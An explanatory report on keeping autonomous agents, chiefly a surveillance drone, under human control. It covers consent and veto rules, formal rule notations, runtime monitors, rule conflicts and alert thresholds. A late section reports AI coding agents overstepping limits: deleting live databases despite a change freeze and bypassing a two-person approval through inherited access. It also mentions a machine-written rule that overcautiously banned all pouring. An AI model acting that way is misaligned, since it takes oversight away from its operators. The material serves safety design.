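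- under management by consent, the agent acts only if an approval arrives, and silence counts as a refusal;
- under management by exception, the agent acts at *t* + *w* unless an objection arrives first, and silence counts as permission.

If the operator answers every request in time, the drone takes the same actions whether its fallback is to act or to hold. The fallback makes a difference when the operator is busy or asleep, or when the radio is broken. A site that chooses management by exception is therefore choosing to let the drone act in those circumstances. A drone that holds uses its battery while it waits and may lose sight of the van. The best fallback depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm from a wrong action.

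Under management by exception, if the waiting period *w* starts when the drone sends its message, the drone can gain permission to act even if a radio failure kept the message from reaching the operator. Starting *w* when the operator acknowledges the message gives the drone some evidence that a person knew of the plan and had time to object. The drone must then wait for an acknowledgement, so until one arrives the rule works like management by consent.

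A rule can determine what an agent does when it cannot reach a human, without the rule's author noticing. One of Myers and Morley's examples has the agent consult about staging bases "when in radio contact". When the agent is out of contact, the rule does not apply and the agent chooses the base itself. That is reasonable for a relief convoy that has to stop somewhere. But if an authorisation requirement for a surveillance drone had the same condition, an intruder could remove the requirement by jamming the radio.

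*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. Many had reason to be wary of automation, since 78.2 per cent said it had surprised them before. The survey did not test how well operators perform under each arrangement. The pilots' conditions also give no clear answer when an armed man approaches the fence, the case that worries a commander most, because the short time favours exception but the critical decision favours consent.

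### Levels of automation and the operator's role

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Academies, 1998) defines automation to include taking over part of a job as well as all of it. Because automation can be partial, researchers have tried to grade it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that became the standard reference. At level 1 the person makes every decision, and at level 10 the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the person.

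*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the user's role. The five roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the subject, referring to a user who does most of the planning and calls on the agent for help. The table places the rules for a surveillance drone on both scales.

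| Arrangement | What the drone does | Sheridan and Verplank | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Sets out the options, perhaps recommends one, and leaves the choice to the commander | About level 2 or 3 | Consultant |
| Management by consent | Selects an action and carries it out if the commander approves | Level 5 | Approver |
| Management by exception | Selects an action and tells the commander in time to stop it | Level 6 | Between approver and observer |
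| Notification after the act | Acts, then tells the commander what it did | Level 7 | Closest to observer |

At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the agent waits if the human doesn't respond, but at level 6 it goes ahead once the time for a veto runs out. The newer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has no level for a timed veto. Its approver has to respond before the agent can go on, and its observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. A commander with 30 seconds to veto a descent has more power than an observer, but less than an approver if the commander is busy with something else and may miss the deadline.

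The essay is more useful where it distinguishes a consultant from an approver. Its agent asks a consultant what the report should achieve, but gives an approver a finished choice to confirm. Myers and Morley's two rules differ in the same way, and the difference affects what the operator has to know. A commander choosing between two vehicles needs information about both, while a commander asked to approve following the red one can decide with information about that vehicle alone, and may never learn that there was a second.

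Both scales work better as labels for single rules than as descriptions of a whole machine. The drone at the compound flies its route without asking, reports persons after detecting them, and may need permission to descend. These actions fall at three different levels, so calling it "a level 5 drone" would be wrong about most of what it does. Neither scale covers who decides that a question is necessary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open problem how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. With a written authorisation requirement, a person has made that judgement beforehand, at least for the cases that person thought of.

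### No authority, or no question

An agent that acts without a required approval may have lacked the authority to act, or it may have had the authority but skipped a required step. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 596 records of software agents at work, separates these cases by first checking whether the user authorised that class of action. If the user asked the agent to compare hotels and it books one, it has acted outside its authority, which the paper calls a violation of the goal constraint. If the user did ask it to book a hotel, but it submits the order without confirming the price and the cancellation policy, the paper calls this a violation of the procedural constraint.

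A surveillance drone that follows a vehicle without asking may have made one of two errors. If the commander only asked it to report vehicles near the fence, it acted outside its authority. If its orders were to follow suspicious vehicles but confirm each one first, it skipped a required confirmation. Both flights would look the same to an observer, but they need different fixes. In the first case, somebody has to narrow what the drone is able to do or make its task clearer. In the second, the commander wanted suspicious vehicles followed, and the drone lacked only the check that would have caught a wrong choice of vehicle.

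The distinction is less clear for authorisation requirements than for hotels, because sometimes the confirmation is the authorisation. If the drone has no general permission to follow vehicles and can obtain it only case by case, then failing to ask and acting without authority are the same failure. They are different failures only when the drone needs both a standing permission for the class of action and a confirmation for each instance. Anyone writing an authorisation requirement should state which arrangement they intend.

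*HINTBench* also covers errors about the state of the task. Wang and colleagues count it as such an error when a payment system times out and the agent carries on as though the payment had gone through, or when the agent treats a pending confirmation as given. A drone under management by consent makes the same error if it asks to descend, gets no reply and descends anyway. It recognises its limits but treats an unanswered request as an approved one. The same descent would be correct under management by exception.

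Machines have difficulty telling these failures apart afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested how well leading language models from the first half of 2026 could find the risky steps in a record and choose the right category out of five. The best model scored about 46 out of 100, compared with about 82 for trained people. Most of the records were synthetic, none came from surveillance, and newer models may do better. Sites can make the job much easier for any auditor by logging each request with its answer, the approver, the exact scope and when the approval ended.

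## Writing the rules so that a machine can enforce them

The examples here are two rules for the drone at the compound. "Report every armed person within ten seconds" is a notification duty, and "do not leave the permitted area without approval" is an authorisation requirement. A human guard could follow both as written, but a program can only check conditions that somebody has defined. Each notation below requires the rule's author to define some of the missing details but leaves others open.

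### Structured English

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009, keeps ordinary English but fixes the order of the clauses. "While" introduces a state, "when" introduces an event, and "shall" introduces what the system must do. "If ... then" replaces "when" for unwanted events. The reporting rule becomes:

> While on patrol, when the detector first returns "armed person" for a tracked figure with a score of at least 0.6, the drone shall deliver a notice to the commander within 10 seconds.

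The area rule is harder to write because EARS has no keyword for "unless". The author has to turn the missing approval into a state:

> The drone shall stay within 200 metres of the compound unless it holds a valid approval to leave.
>
> If an approval expires while the drone is outside this area, the drone shall return to it.

The last sentence covers a case that the original rule ignored, and finding such cases is the main benefit of the exercise. But the result is still written in English, and a programmer would have to ask what makes an approval "valid".

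A list of questions also helps in writing the rules. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) offer 17 in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, for teams of drones under human supervision. The questions include what triggers a command and which decisions the drone may normally make alone. Their main example is a river rescue, developed with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. A drone with a high autonomy level starts tracking a likely victim at once, while one with a low level first asks a person to confirm the sighting. They also tried the questions on a building fire, but answered them from earlier meetings with the firefighters, so the list still needs a test with people who are stating their requirements for the first time.

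### Obligations and authorisations in KAoS

KAoS, a policy system from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, turns the sentences into data that software can process. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, describe four types of policy. A positive authorisation permits an action and a negative authorisation forbids it. A positive obligation requires an action, and a negative obligation waives that requirement. Each policy refers to a class of actions in an ontology, a structured vocabulary in which "send a radio notice", for instance, can be a kind of "transmit". The two rules might look like this:

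| Field | Reporting rule | Area rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Positive obligation | Negative authorisation |
| Actor | Any patrol drone | Any patrol drone |
| Action | Send the commander a notice within 10 seconds | Move to a point outside the permitted area |
| Trigger | Detection of an armed person with a score of at least 0.6 | None needed |
| Priority | 5 | 8 |

An approval can then be a separate policy that gives one drone a positive authorisation, with a priority above 8, to make one crossing in the next five minutes. The commander could add it during the flight, because KAoS policies govern an agent without changing its code or needing its cooperation. Adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds on a computer of the time.

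Jung and colleagues also note that an obligation commits some of an agent's resources, which limits what else it can do. The commander at the marketplace saw this when the duty to report every person slowed the patrol.

### The rules as formulas

Metric temporal logic, which Koymans introduced in 1990, describes what must be true at which moments and how much time may pass between them. The reporting rule is:

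∀x □( detect(x) → ◇[0,10] notify(x) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- ∀x means "for every x", where x is a figure the drone is tracking.
- □ means "at every moment of the patrol".
- detect(x) is true at the moment when the detector first returns "armed person" for x with a score of at least 0.6.
- → means "if the left side is true, so is the right side".
- ◇[0,10] means "at some moment between now and 10 seconds from now".
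- notify(x) is true when the commander's device receives a notice about x.

So whenever the detector first classifies a figure as armed, a notice about that figure has to arrive within ten seconds. (The ∀ strictly belongs to an extension of the logic that can talk about individual objects.)

For the area rule, let *a* be an action that takes the drone out of the permitted area and *g* its target, such as a white van the drone wants to follow. A first attempt is:

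∀a ∀g □( do(a, g) → ◆[0,300] approve(a, g) )

Here do(a, g) is true when the drone starts action *a* on target *g*, and approve(a, g) is true when the commander approves that action for that target. The symbol ◆[0,300] means "at some moment in the past 300 seconds". Both sides of the arrow use the same *a* and *g*, so an approval to follow the white van does not cover following a motorcycle, which changes *g*, or landing beside the van, which changes *a*. An approval no longer counts after 300 seconds.

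This version still has two holes. The drone may leave as often as it likes during the five minutes, and the commander cannot take the approval back. The operator S, for "since", closes both:

∀a ∀g □( do(a, g) → ( ¬cancel(a, g) S[0,300] approve(a, g) ) )

The sign ¬ means "not". The part in the inner brackets requires an approval within the past 300 seconds and no cancellation since then. cancel(a, g) becomes true if the commander revokes the approval, or just after the drone starts the approved crossing, when the system marks the approval as used.

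Even this formula governs only when the drone leaves. A drone that leaves in the 299th second is allowed to stay out all night. To limit the whole trip, whoever writes the rule would have to replace do(a, g) with a statement that is true as long as the drone is outside, and mark the approval as used only when the drone comes back.

Few people who run a guarded site could write such formulas unaided. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* by Menghi and colleagues (2019) therefore collects common mission requirements and gives a temporal-logic formula for each. The reporting rule matches their pattern for a delayed reaction, □(p → ◇q), with a deadline added. The closest match to the area rule is a pattern that keeps a robot out of a place until some condition has come true. After that, the pattern places no limit on entry, whereas an approval should cover only one crossing. The catalogue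 provides a correct starting point, but whoever writes the rule still has to specify when the commander's consent expires.

### AgentSpec

A formula only describes which flights comply. A runtime monitor enforces it during the flight by checking each action before it takes effect. The monitor is a program outside the agent's own decision-making, whereas in TIGER the agent itself checked its chosen plan for required permissions.

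Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such checks. It is mainly for agents built on language models. A rule has a trigger, a list of conditions to check, and a response to enforce. With invented names for the events and conditions, the drone's rules are:

```
rule @report_armed_person
trigger armed_person_detected
check !already_notified
enforce invoke_action(notify_commander)
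end

rule @leave_permitted_area
trigger before_move
check destination_outside_area
      !valid_approval
enforce user_inspection
end
```

An exclamation mark means "not". The response follows only if every condition in the list is true. "invoke_action" carries out a given action, and "user_inspection" asks the user whether to proceed. AgentSpec can also stop the agent or make its language model reconsider.

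These rules are much easier to read than the formulas, partly because they leave out the difficult parts. A programmer has to write "valid_approval" as a function that returns true or false after checking the action, the target and the expiry time. The rules also omit the ten-second deadline. The monitor calls for a notice as soon as the trigger occurs, which should normally be fast enough, but nothing in the rule would detect a late or failed delivery.

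AgentSpec's approval process would also need to change before it suited a patrol. Its formal definition covers a user who permits the action and one who stops it, but not one who never replies. If the user says no, the agent's whole task ends, so a commander who refused one boundary crossing would end the patrol, even though the drone could have stayed inside the boundary.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave agents that write and run code 750 risky instructions and report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe runs. With the rules in place, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, down from a high of 79 per cent in the category of breaking and dropping things. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation of traffic law.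 The checks took a few milliseconds, excluding time spent waiting for a person.

These results are good, but the team wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered, so the results are weaker evidence of how well such rules handle hazards nobody has described. When a language model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

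In the code experiment, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, let 58 of them run because they judged them harmless. A monitor that blocked everything it flagged would have blocked those 58 as well. But the researchers had the expertise and time to read each program, and a commander on a night shift may have neither.

### Blocking an action and making one happen

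A monitor needs different powers to enforce the area rule than to enforce the reporting rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why by considering monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before it takes a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the monitor can recognise it from what has happened so far. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, a technical term unrelated to injury.

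The monitor can enforce the area rule. It sits between the drone's planner and its flight controls, keeps a list of approvals, and refuses any command that would take the drone out of the area without approval. Refusing those commands is enough to keep the drone inside.

A monitor that can only refuse commands or halt the drone cannot make it send a notice. If the reporting rule had no deadline and required only that the drone report each armed person eventually, the monitor could never declare a violation during the patrol, because the drone might still report later. The ten-second deadline creates a definite moment of violation, but a halting monitor still cannot enforce the rule, because halting the drone in the tenth second leaves the commander without a notice. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2013) draws the distinction needed here, between actions that a monitor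 can prevent and events, such as the tick of a clock, that it can only observe.

A monitor for the reporting rule must therefore be able to add actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described such monitors, called edit automata, in 2005. They can suppress a step the program attempts or insert one it did not choose. AgentSpec can do both, using "stop" to halt the agent and "invoke_action" to insert an action.

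For the drone, the monitor could watch the detector's output and start a timer at each new armed person. If a notice takes up to *m* seconds to deliver, the deadline is *d* seconds and the detection occurred at time *t*, the monitor has to send the notice itself by

*t* + *d* − *m*

If a notice must arrive within ten seconds and delivery takes two, the monitor sends it after eight seconds if the agent has not. The monitor needs its own connection to the detector and the radio. If it learned of detections only from the agent, it would miss any that the agent failed to report. It may be simpler to have the monitor send every notice immediately and let the agent add details later. Even then, the guarantee covers only sending, because no program can deliver a notice when the radio isn't working.

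### An approval for one exact action

The second formula for the area rule, with its matching action and target, has a close counterpart in working software. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and monitor for agents that use tools such as email. The core of the monitor runs in Lean, a language in which programmers can write computer-checked proofs about a program. In the paper's main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report, but only once.

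In Agenra, a reviewer can approve one exact call, such as sending an email. The approval records the operation and the specific values it will use, and the monitor marks the approval as used before the email goes out. The monitor rejects the call if the agent edits the text after approval, or if it generates identical text again, because the new text is a different object from the one the reviewer approved. The approval still counts as used if the mail service fails to send the email.

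At the compound, this strictness is mostly welcome because it would tie each approval to one tracked van. But a drone that turned back in a gust just after starting its crossing would have to request approval again.

Shivakumar and colleagues found a less obvious problem with changing permissions. Suppose the drone has two permissions, the first for one exit to the north and the second for one exit to the south, and the monitor uses the first on the list that fits. The drone can go south and then north. If the commander widens the first permission to cover either direction, going south uses up that permission and leaves only the one for the south. The drone can then no longer go north, but it can make a second trip south, which nobody intended.

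Agenra can check whether a change would break existing workflows before anyone installs it. In a test on 51 changes that the team wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two passes because it keeps every existing workflow, but it also allows the second email that the policy was meant to prevent.

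The proofs do not show that Agenra's policies protect better than simpler code. In trials with two language models under attack and no guard, one model sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs and the other in one of 20. Agenra and a guard the team wrote by hand each reduced both counts to zero. The team ran these trials before adding some of the policy's checks and did not use the exact-call approvals.

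### Simple checks and broken instructions

A monitor can be much simpler than Agenra. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short checks to a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's booking tools carried out any correctly formed command, even if company policy forbade it, so the agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket without seeing an error. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

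Each check compared a proposed command with the database before the command took effect. With GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, the checks raised the share of successful tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a test of the same size as the first, which the team did not repeat. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs because the check relied on the booking record rather than the customer's claims. A drone's monitor should similarly look for a recorded approval rather than rely on a radio message claiming that the commander has agreed.

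The checks varied widely in accuracy. All 161 blocks by the cancellation check were correct, but only two of the 42 by the baggage check were. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, even when it is wrong, so somebody has to audit each check separately. The agent also does not learn from a block what to do instead. In one task, it kept running into the same refusal and never found a permitted way to finish.

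If a check crashed, the airline system let the command through. That would be wrong for the area rule, where a crashed check should keep the drone inside the area. For the reporting rule, sending an unnecessary notice is safer than sending none. A site therefore has to decide, for each rule, what the system does when the check crashes.

Reddy and colleagues found no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already blocked forbidden commands. By the same reasoning, the 200-metre limit belongs in the drone's flight controller if the controller can block boundary crossings. The monitor then only has to lift the limit for an approved trip.

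The alternative is to tell the agent the rule and rely on it to comply. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public collections. In 81 of them, people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. Some of these involved an agent breaking a constraint somebody had set in advance, though the paper gives no separate count for them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A Cursor coding agent deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left little time to intervene.

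A formal sign-off can fail as well. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China then went down for roughly 13 hours. A monitor has to cover every route to the action, including any available through a technician's account. These incidents do not show how often agents break their constraints, since the collections contain only incidents that became public. They are enough to show that the area rule needs a safeguard beyond a sentence in the drone's instructions.

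### What the monitor takes on trust

Every version of the reporting rule begins with a detection. If the detector misses an armed man, detect(x) is never true, so the formula "if detect, then notify" is satisfied and the monitor records full compliance. A better monitor would not help, because it would rely on the same detector. The area rule depends in the same way on the drone's estimate of its own position.

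Approvals have the same limit, since approve(a, g) is true whether the commander studied the picture for a minute or pressed "yes" to silence the tablet. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor verifies only that an approval exists and has not been used, and that it relies on the reviewer's judgement. A site could make the monitor refuse approvals from anyone who had not opened the image. That would exclude the laziest approvals, but a reviewer could still open the image without assessing it.

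### When the rules conflict

Suppose the commander orders radio silence from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., and the drone detects an armed man at 3 a.m. The reporting rule requires the drone to transmit, but the order forbids it, so the drone cannot comply with both by radio.

KAoS includes methods for detecting such conflicts, and its ontology makes the task easier. Once the vocabulary records that sending a radio notice is a kind of transmitting, software can detect that an obligation to send a notice overlaps with a ban on transmitting, even though the two policies use different words. Checking the formulas takes more care. A solver used only to check whether all the rules can be true together will report that they can, because a night without armed men satisfies both. A more useful check is whether some possible sequence of events leaves the drone with no permitted course of action, such as the detection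 of armed men when at least ten seconds of silence remain.

Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) classify conflicts by their cause in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*. The examples below are for the compound.

| Type of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | Report by radio, and keep radio silence |
| Values with no common measure | Get the clearest possible pictures, and respect the privacy of passers-by |
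| Too little time | Photograph a fleeing car within a minute, and wait for approval to leave the area |
| One action rules out another | Light up the man to identify him, and keep the drone hidden |
| Missing knowledge | Stay inside the area when satellite positioning has failed |

They argue that conflicts arising from the wording of the rules are the easiest to remove beforehand. Those that depend on events are harder, because nobody can foresee every combination of events.

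The usual remedy is to rank the rules and follow the higher-ranking one when two conflict. KAoS gives every policy a priority for this purpose. If radio silence outranks reporting, the drone stores its notice until 4 a.m. This is simple to enforce and easy to predict, but the drone delays its notice whether a man is a kilometre away or climbing the fence. Writing an exception into the radio silence order, such as "except for armed persons within 50 metres", is usually better than ranking whole rules.

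Ranking duties doesn't help when two cases of the same duty conflict, so the machine needs another way to choose. In a simulation by Jones and colleagues, an uncrewed ship has to protect merchant vessels from pirates, and four attacks begin at once. It can reach only one in time. Over 1,000 simulated cases, it prevented more ransom by weighing each ship's likely ransom against its own chance of arriving in time than by going to the nearest or the most valuable ship. This advantage depended on current information. When some merchant ships had received water cannons and the uncrewed ship did not take this into account, it sometimes defended ships that could have defended themselves. The drone faces the same problem if it has to keep two armed men on opposite sides of the compound in view, though it can easily report both.

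Weighing pros and cons also has a flaw, as another simulation by Jones and colleagues shows. The ship has limited fuel and urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. A policy that weighed rescue against return sometimes abandoned a sailor it had already spotted, while a policy that never did this performed nearly as well overall. Jones and colleagues used their own judgment of what people would expect of the ship and did not survey anyone, but few commanders would disagree that it should not abandon a sailor it has spotted.

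Sometimes the agent can avoid the conflict. In a third scenario, the ship has to choose between responding to a pirate attack and responding to an unidentified object adrift. It sends a small aircraft to mark the object with a beacon and goes after the pirates. During radio silence, a patrol drone within sight of the commander could signal with a lamp. The KAoS version of the reporting rule allows this if the signal reaches the commander within ten seconds, because the rule requires a notice and does not mention radio.

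An approval that arrives too late is harder to avoid. As with a notice, the operator's reply and the action that follows must both fit into the time available. If a fleeing car must be photographed within 60 seconds and the flight takes 25, the commander has 35 seconds to answer. Whether that is enough depends on what else the commander is dealing with that night, so it can't be determined from the rules alone. Whoever writes the rules has to assume a realistic response time and test the rules against it.

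Jones and colleagues want agents to resolve unforeseen conflicts themselves, including by departing from a constraint when people would find that reasonable. This may suit a choice between two duties, but it does not suit an authorisation requirement, whose purpose is to take a decision away from the agent. If the drone could decide that a fleeing car justified an unapproved crossing, the monitor would have to allow the crossing and could no longer enforce the area rule.

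The commander can decide the matter in advance instead. Agrawal and colleagues describe a design for a drone that searches for a person in the sea and normally flies home when its battery runs low. If it has found the person and no other help is near, it lands on the water and serves as a beacon, but a human can restore the normal behaviour. For the fleeing car, the commander could give standing approval to follow a vehicle up to 400 metres from the compound. Without that approval, the drone should stay at the boundary and take the best photograph it can from there.

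## Which detections are worth an alert

The reporting rule for the compound has so far used a confidence threshold of 0.6, and nothing has justified that number. Three quantities help to choose a better one. The base rate *p* is the share of the people in view who really are armed. The detection rate *h* is the share of armed people whom the detector flags, and the false alarm rate *f* is the share of unarmed people whom it flags. Together they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

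PPV = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a made-up example, suppose the drone sees 1,000 people, two of whom are armed. The detector catches 95 per cent of armed people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it flags 1.9 armed people and about ten unarmed people, so the commander receives about 12 alerts, of which 16 per cent are correct.

This detector is right about 99 per cent of the people it sees, as its maker could truthfully advertise, but five out of six alerts the commander receives would be wrong. Unarmed people outnumber armed people by 499 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the armed people do. False alarm rates in real monitoring systems can be just as high. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) cites a hospital study in which 86 per cent of the alarms in a paediatric intensive care unit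 were false.

The same detector's PPV depends on how common armed people are where it is used. In a laboratory test where half the images show an armed person, 99 per cent of its alerts would be correct, compared with 0.2 per cent at a site where two people in 100,000 are armed. This is one reason good test results may not carry over to a school. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. ZeroEyes told the magazine that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Neither the PPV nor the detection rate can be calculated from that number, because it leaves out false alarms and the guns the system missed. It also includes alerts about fake guns as successes.

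A false alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per look or per person. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unarmed people each time it looks, and looks at each person ten times, would flag almost 10 per cent of them at least once if its errors were independent. But an umbrella that resembles a rifle in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so the true figure would lie between 1 and 10 per cent.

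### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more armed people. The better its scores separate armed people from unarmed ones, the fewer armed people it misses for a given number of false alarms. The table below continues the invented example with 100,000 people, 200 of them armed. It assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

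| Threshold | Armed people flagged | Armed people missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 198 | 2 | 4,990 | 4% |
| As in the example | 190 | 10 | 998 | 16% |
| High | 162 | 38 | 100 | 62% |
| Very high | 120 | 80 | 10 | 92% |

A commander who wants believable alerts might pick the last row, and would then miss two armed people in every five. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, chooses the threshold from the costs of the two errors instead. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *q* the probability that the person in this particular image is armed. Staying silent costs *qM* on average, and sending an alert costs (1 − *q*)*F*. The alert is worth sending when silence would cost more, which means when

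*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the drone should report anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being armed. Of the four thresholds in the table, the one from the example is then the best. Its 998 false alarms and ten misses are as bad as 1,998 false alarms, compared with 3,900 for the high threshold. The high threshold is best if a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low threshold is best if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

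The detector's score is usually not the same thing as *q*. A detector that learned from pictures full of guns may return 0.6 for a figure who, at this compound, has a 1 per cent chance of being armed. Textbooks therefore often write the rule in terms of the evidence in the image alone. The drone should send an alert when the image is more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

times as likely to come from an armed person as from an unarmed one. With two armed people in 1,000 and a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the image has to be about five times as likely. If armed people were half as common, it would have to be about ten times as likely. A threshold that works at one site can therefore be wrong at the next, even with the same detector and the same costs.

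The PPV is the share of all alerts that are correct, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the weakest alert is correct. At the example's threshold, 16 per cent of alerts are correct, but a figure who only just reaches the threshold has less than a 1 per cent chance of being armed. A site that required every alert to have at least a 50 per cent chance of being correct would be treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm. Many people would accept that for a stolen bicycle, but few would for an armed intruder.

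Estimating the costs is harder than applying the formula. A false alarm at Kenwood High School required only a glance at a phone from some staff, but it also led to four students being handcuffed. A false alarm may also make the operator less likely to respond to the next alert, and a fixed value of *F* leaves out this effect.

### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways an operator can depend on an alarm: compliance, which is responding when it sounds, and reliance, which is assuming nothing is wrong while it is silent, for example by doing paperwork instead of watching the drone's video. A commander who responds to every alert but keeps checking the video in between has high compliance and low reliance.

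In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested the expectation that false alarms reduce only compliance (acting on an alert) and misses reduce only reliance (trusting the aid's silence). In their study, 32 students carried out a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more and reduced both compliance and reliance, even though its silence was reliable.

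Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be genuine. They interrupted students' main task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were genuine. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to that percentage, while the rest tended to answer all the alarms or none.

The best threshold would change if the commander also answered alerts only as often as they were correct. Suppose correct and false alerts look alike. At the lower threshold, the detector flags 95 per cent of armed people, but only 16 per cent of alerts are correct. The commander would answer 16 per cent of them, so about 15 per cent of armed people would get a response. At the very high threshold, the detector flags just 60 per cent of armed people, but the commander would answer 92 per cent of alerts, so about 55 per cent would get a response.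 These percentages fall outside the range the experiment tested, and a commander under threat may be more diligent than a student. Still, the example shows how a detector that misses more armed people can protect a site better if people stop answering the more sensitive one.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is divided on this "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45 per cent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring the true ones or reacting more slowly. Many had redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

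Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) points the other way. Among American tornadoes, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the local share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Both studies are observational, so other differences between places could explain part of either result.

The difference probably arises because air traffic controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their own screens, while a family at home often can't see the tornado. If so, false alarms do most harm when the operator has only the alert to go on. A commander who relies on the drone to watch the far side of a wall is in a similar position to the family, but an image with each alert would let the commander partly check it.

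Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and concluded that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than no aid at all. This limit does not justify using the PPV to reject any detector whose alerts are mostly wrong, because reliability in these experiments usually meant the share of all the aid's judgements that were correct. The compound's detector scores 99 per cent on that measure. The experiments also predate today's detectors and used events common enough to study in an hour or two, so they do not establish how a guard behaves after three quiet months.

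Surveillance also gives people different feedback from the laboratory. The commander discovers most false alarms by looking at the image, but never learns of a missed intruder who takes nothing and leaves no trace. The commander can therefore keep relying heavily on an unreliable detector. A site can test the detector by sending someone past the cameras with a dummy weapon, without telling the commander when, and counting how often an alert follows.

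### Oakland's million alerts

Police in Oakland, California, use 290 Flock Safety cameras to photograph number plates. The software compares each plate with hot lists of plates the police are looking for and raises an alert when it finds a match. Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026) reported that the system generated more than a million alerts in 2025, and that the police turned off alerts for stolen vehicles and plates because they lacked the staff to respond.

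In 2025 the cameras read plates 638,747,333 times and the system generated 1,099,837 alerts, or one every 29 seconds on average. The counts come from the police department's annual report, published in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 4 June.

| Type of alert | Alerts in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 56% |
| Hot list made by another agency | 330,905 | 30% |
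| Hot list made by Oakland police | 111,587 | 10% |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 3% |
| Vehicle linked to a felony | 3,779 | 0.3% |

(The police report prints 92,326 as the felony figure for 2025 and 3,779 as the one for 2024, but only 3,779 makes the 2025 total add up.)

The 653,566 alerts are matches between a plate and a list, so a stolen car that passes ten cameras can account for ten of them. According to the police report, the cameras can read the same plate several times a day, but the report doesn't include a count of distinct vehicles. The department says the alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles are still switched off, so officers were probably never notified of most of these matches.

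The number of correct alerts is unknown. The camera may misread a plate, or the hot list may be out of date, and the department's policy warns of both. Police logged 425 successes with the system in 2025, including 162 arrests, or one success for about every 2,600 alerts. This ratio does not measure the PPV, because a correct alert that nobody follows up produces no success, and some successes came from searches of old plate readings rather than from alerts.

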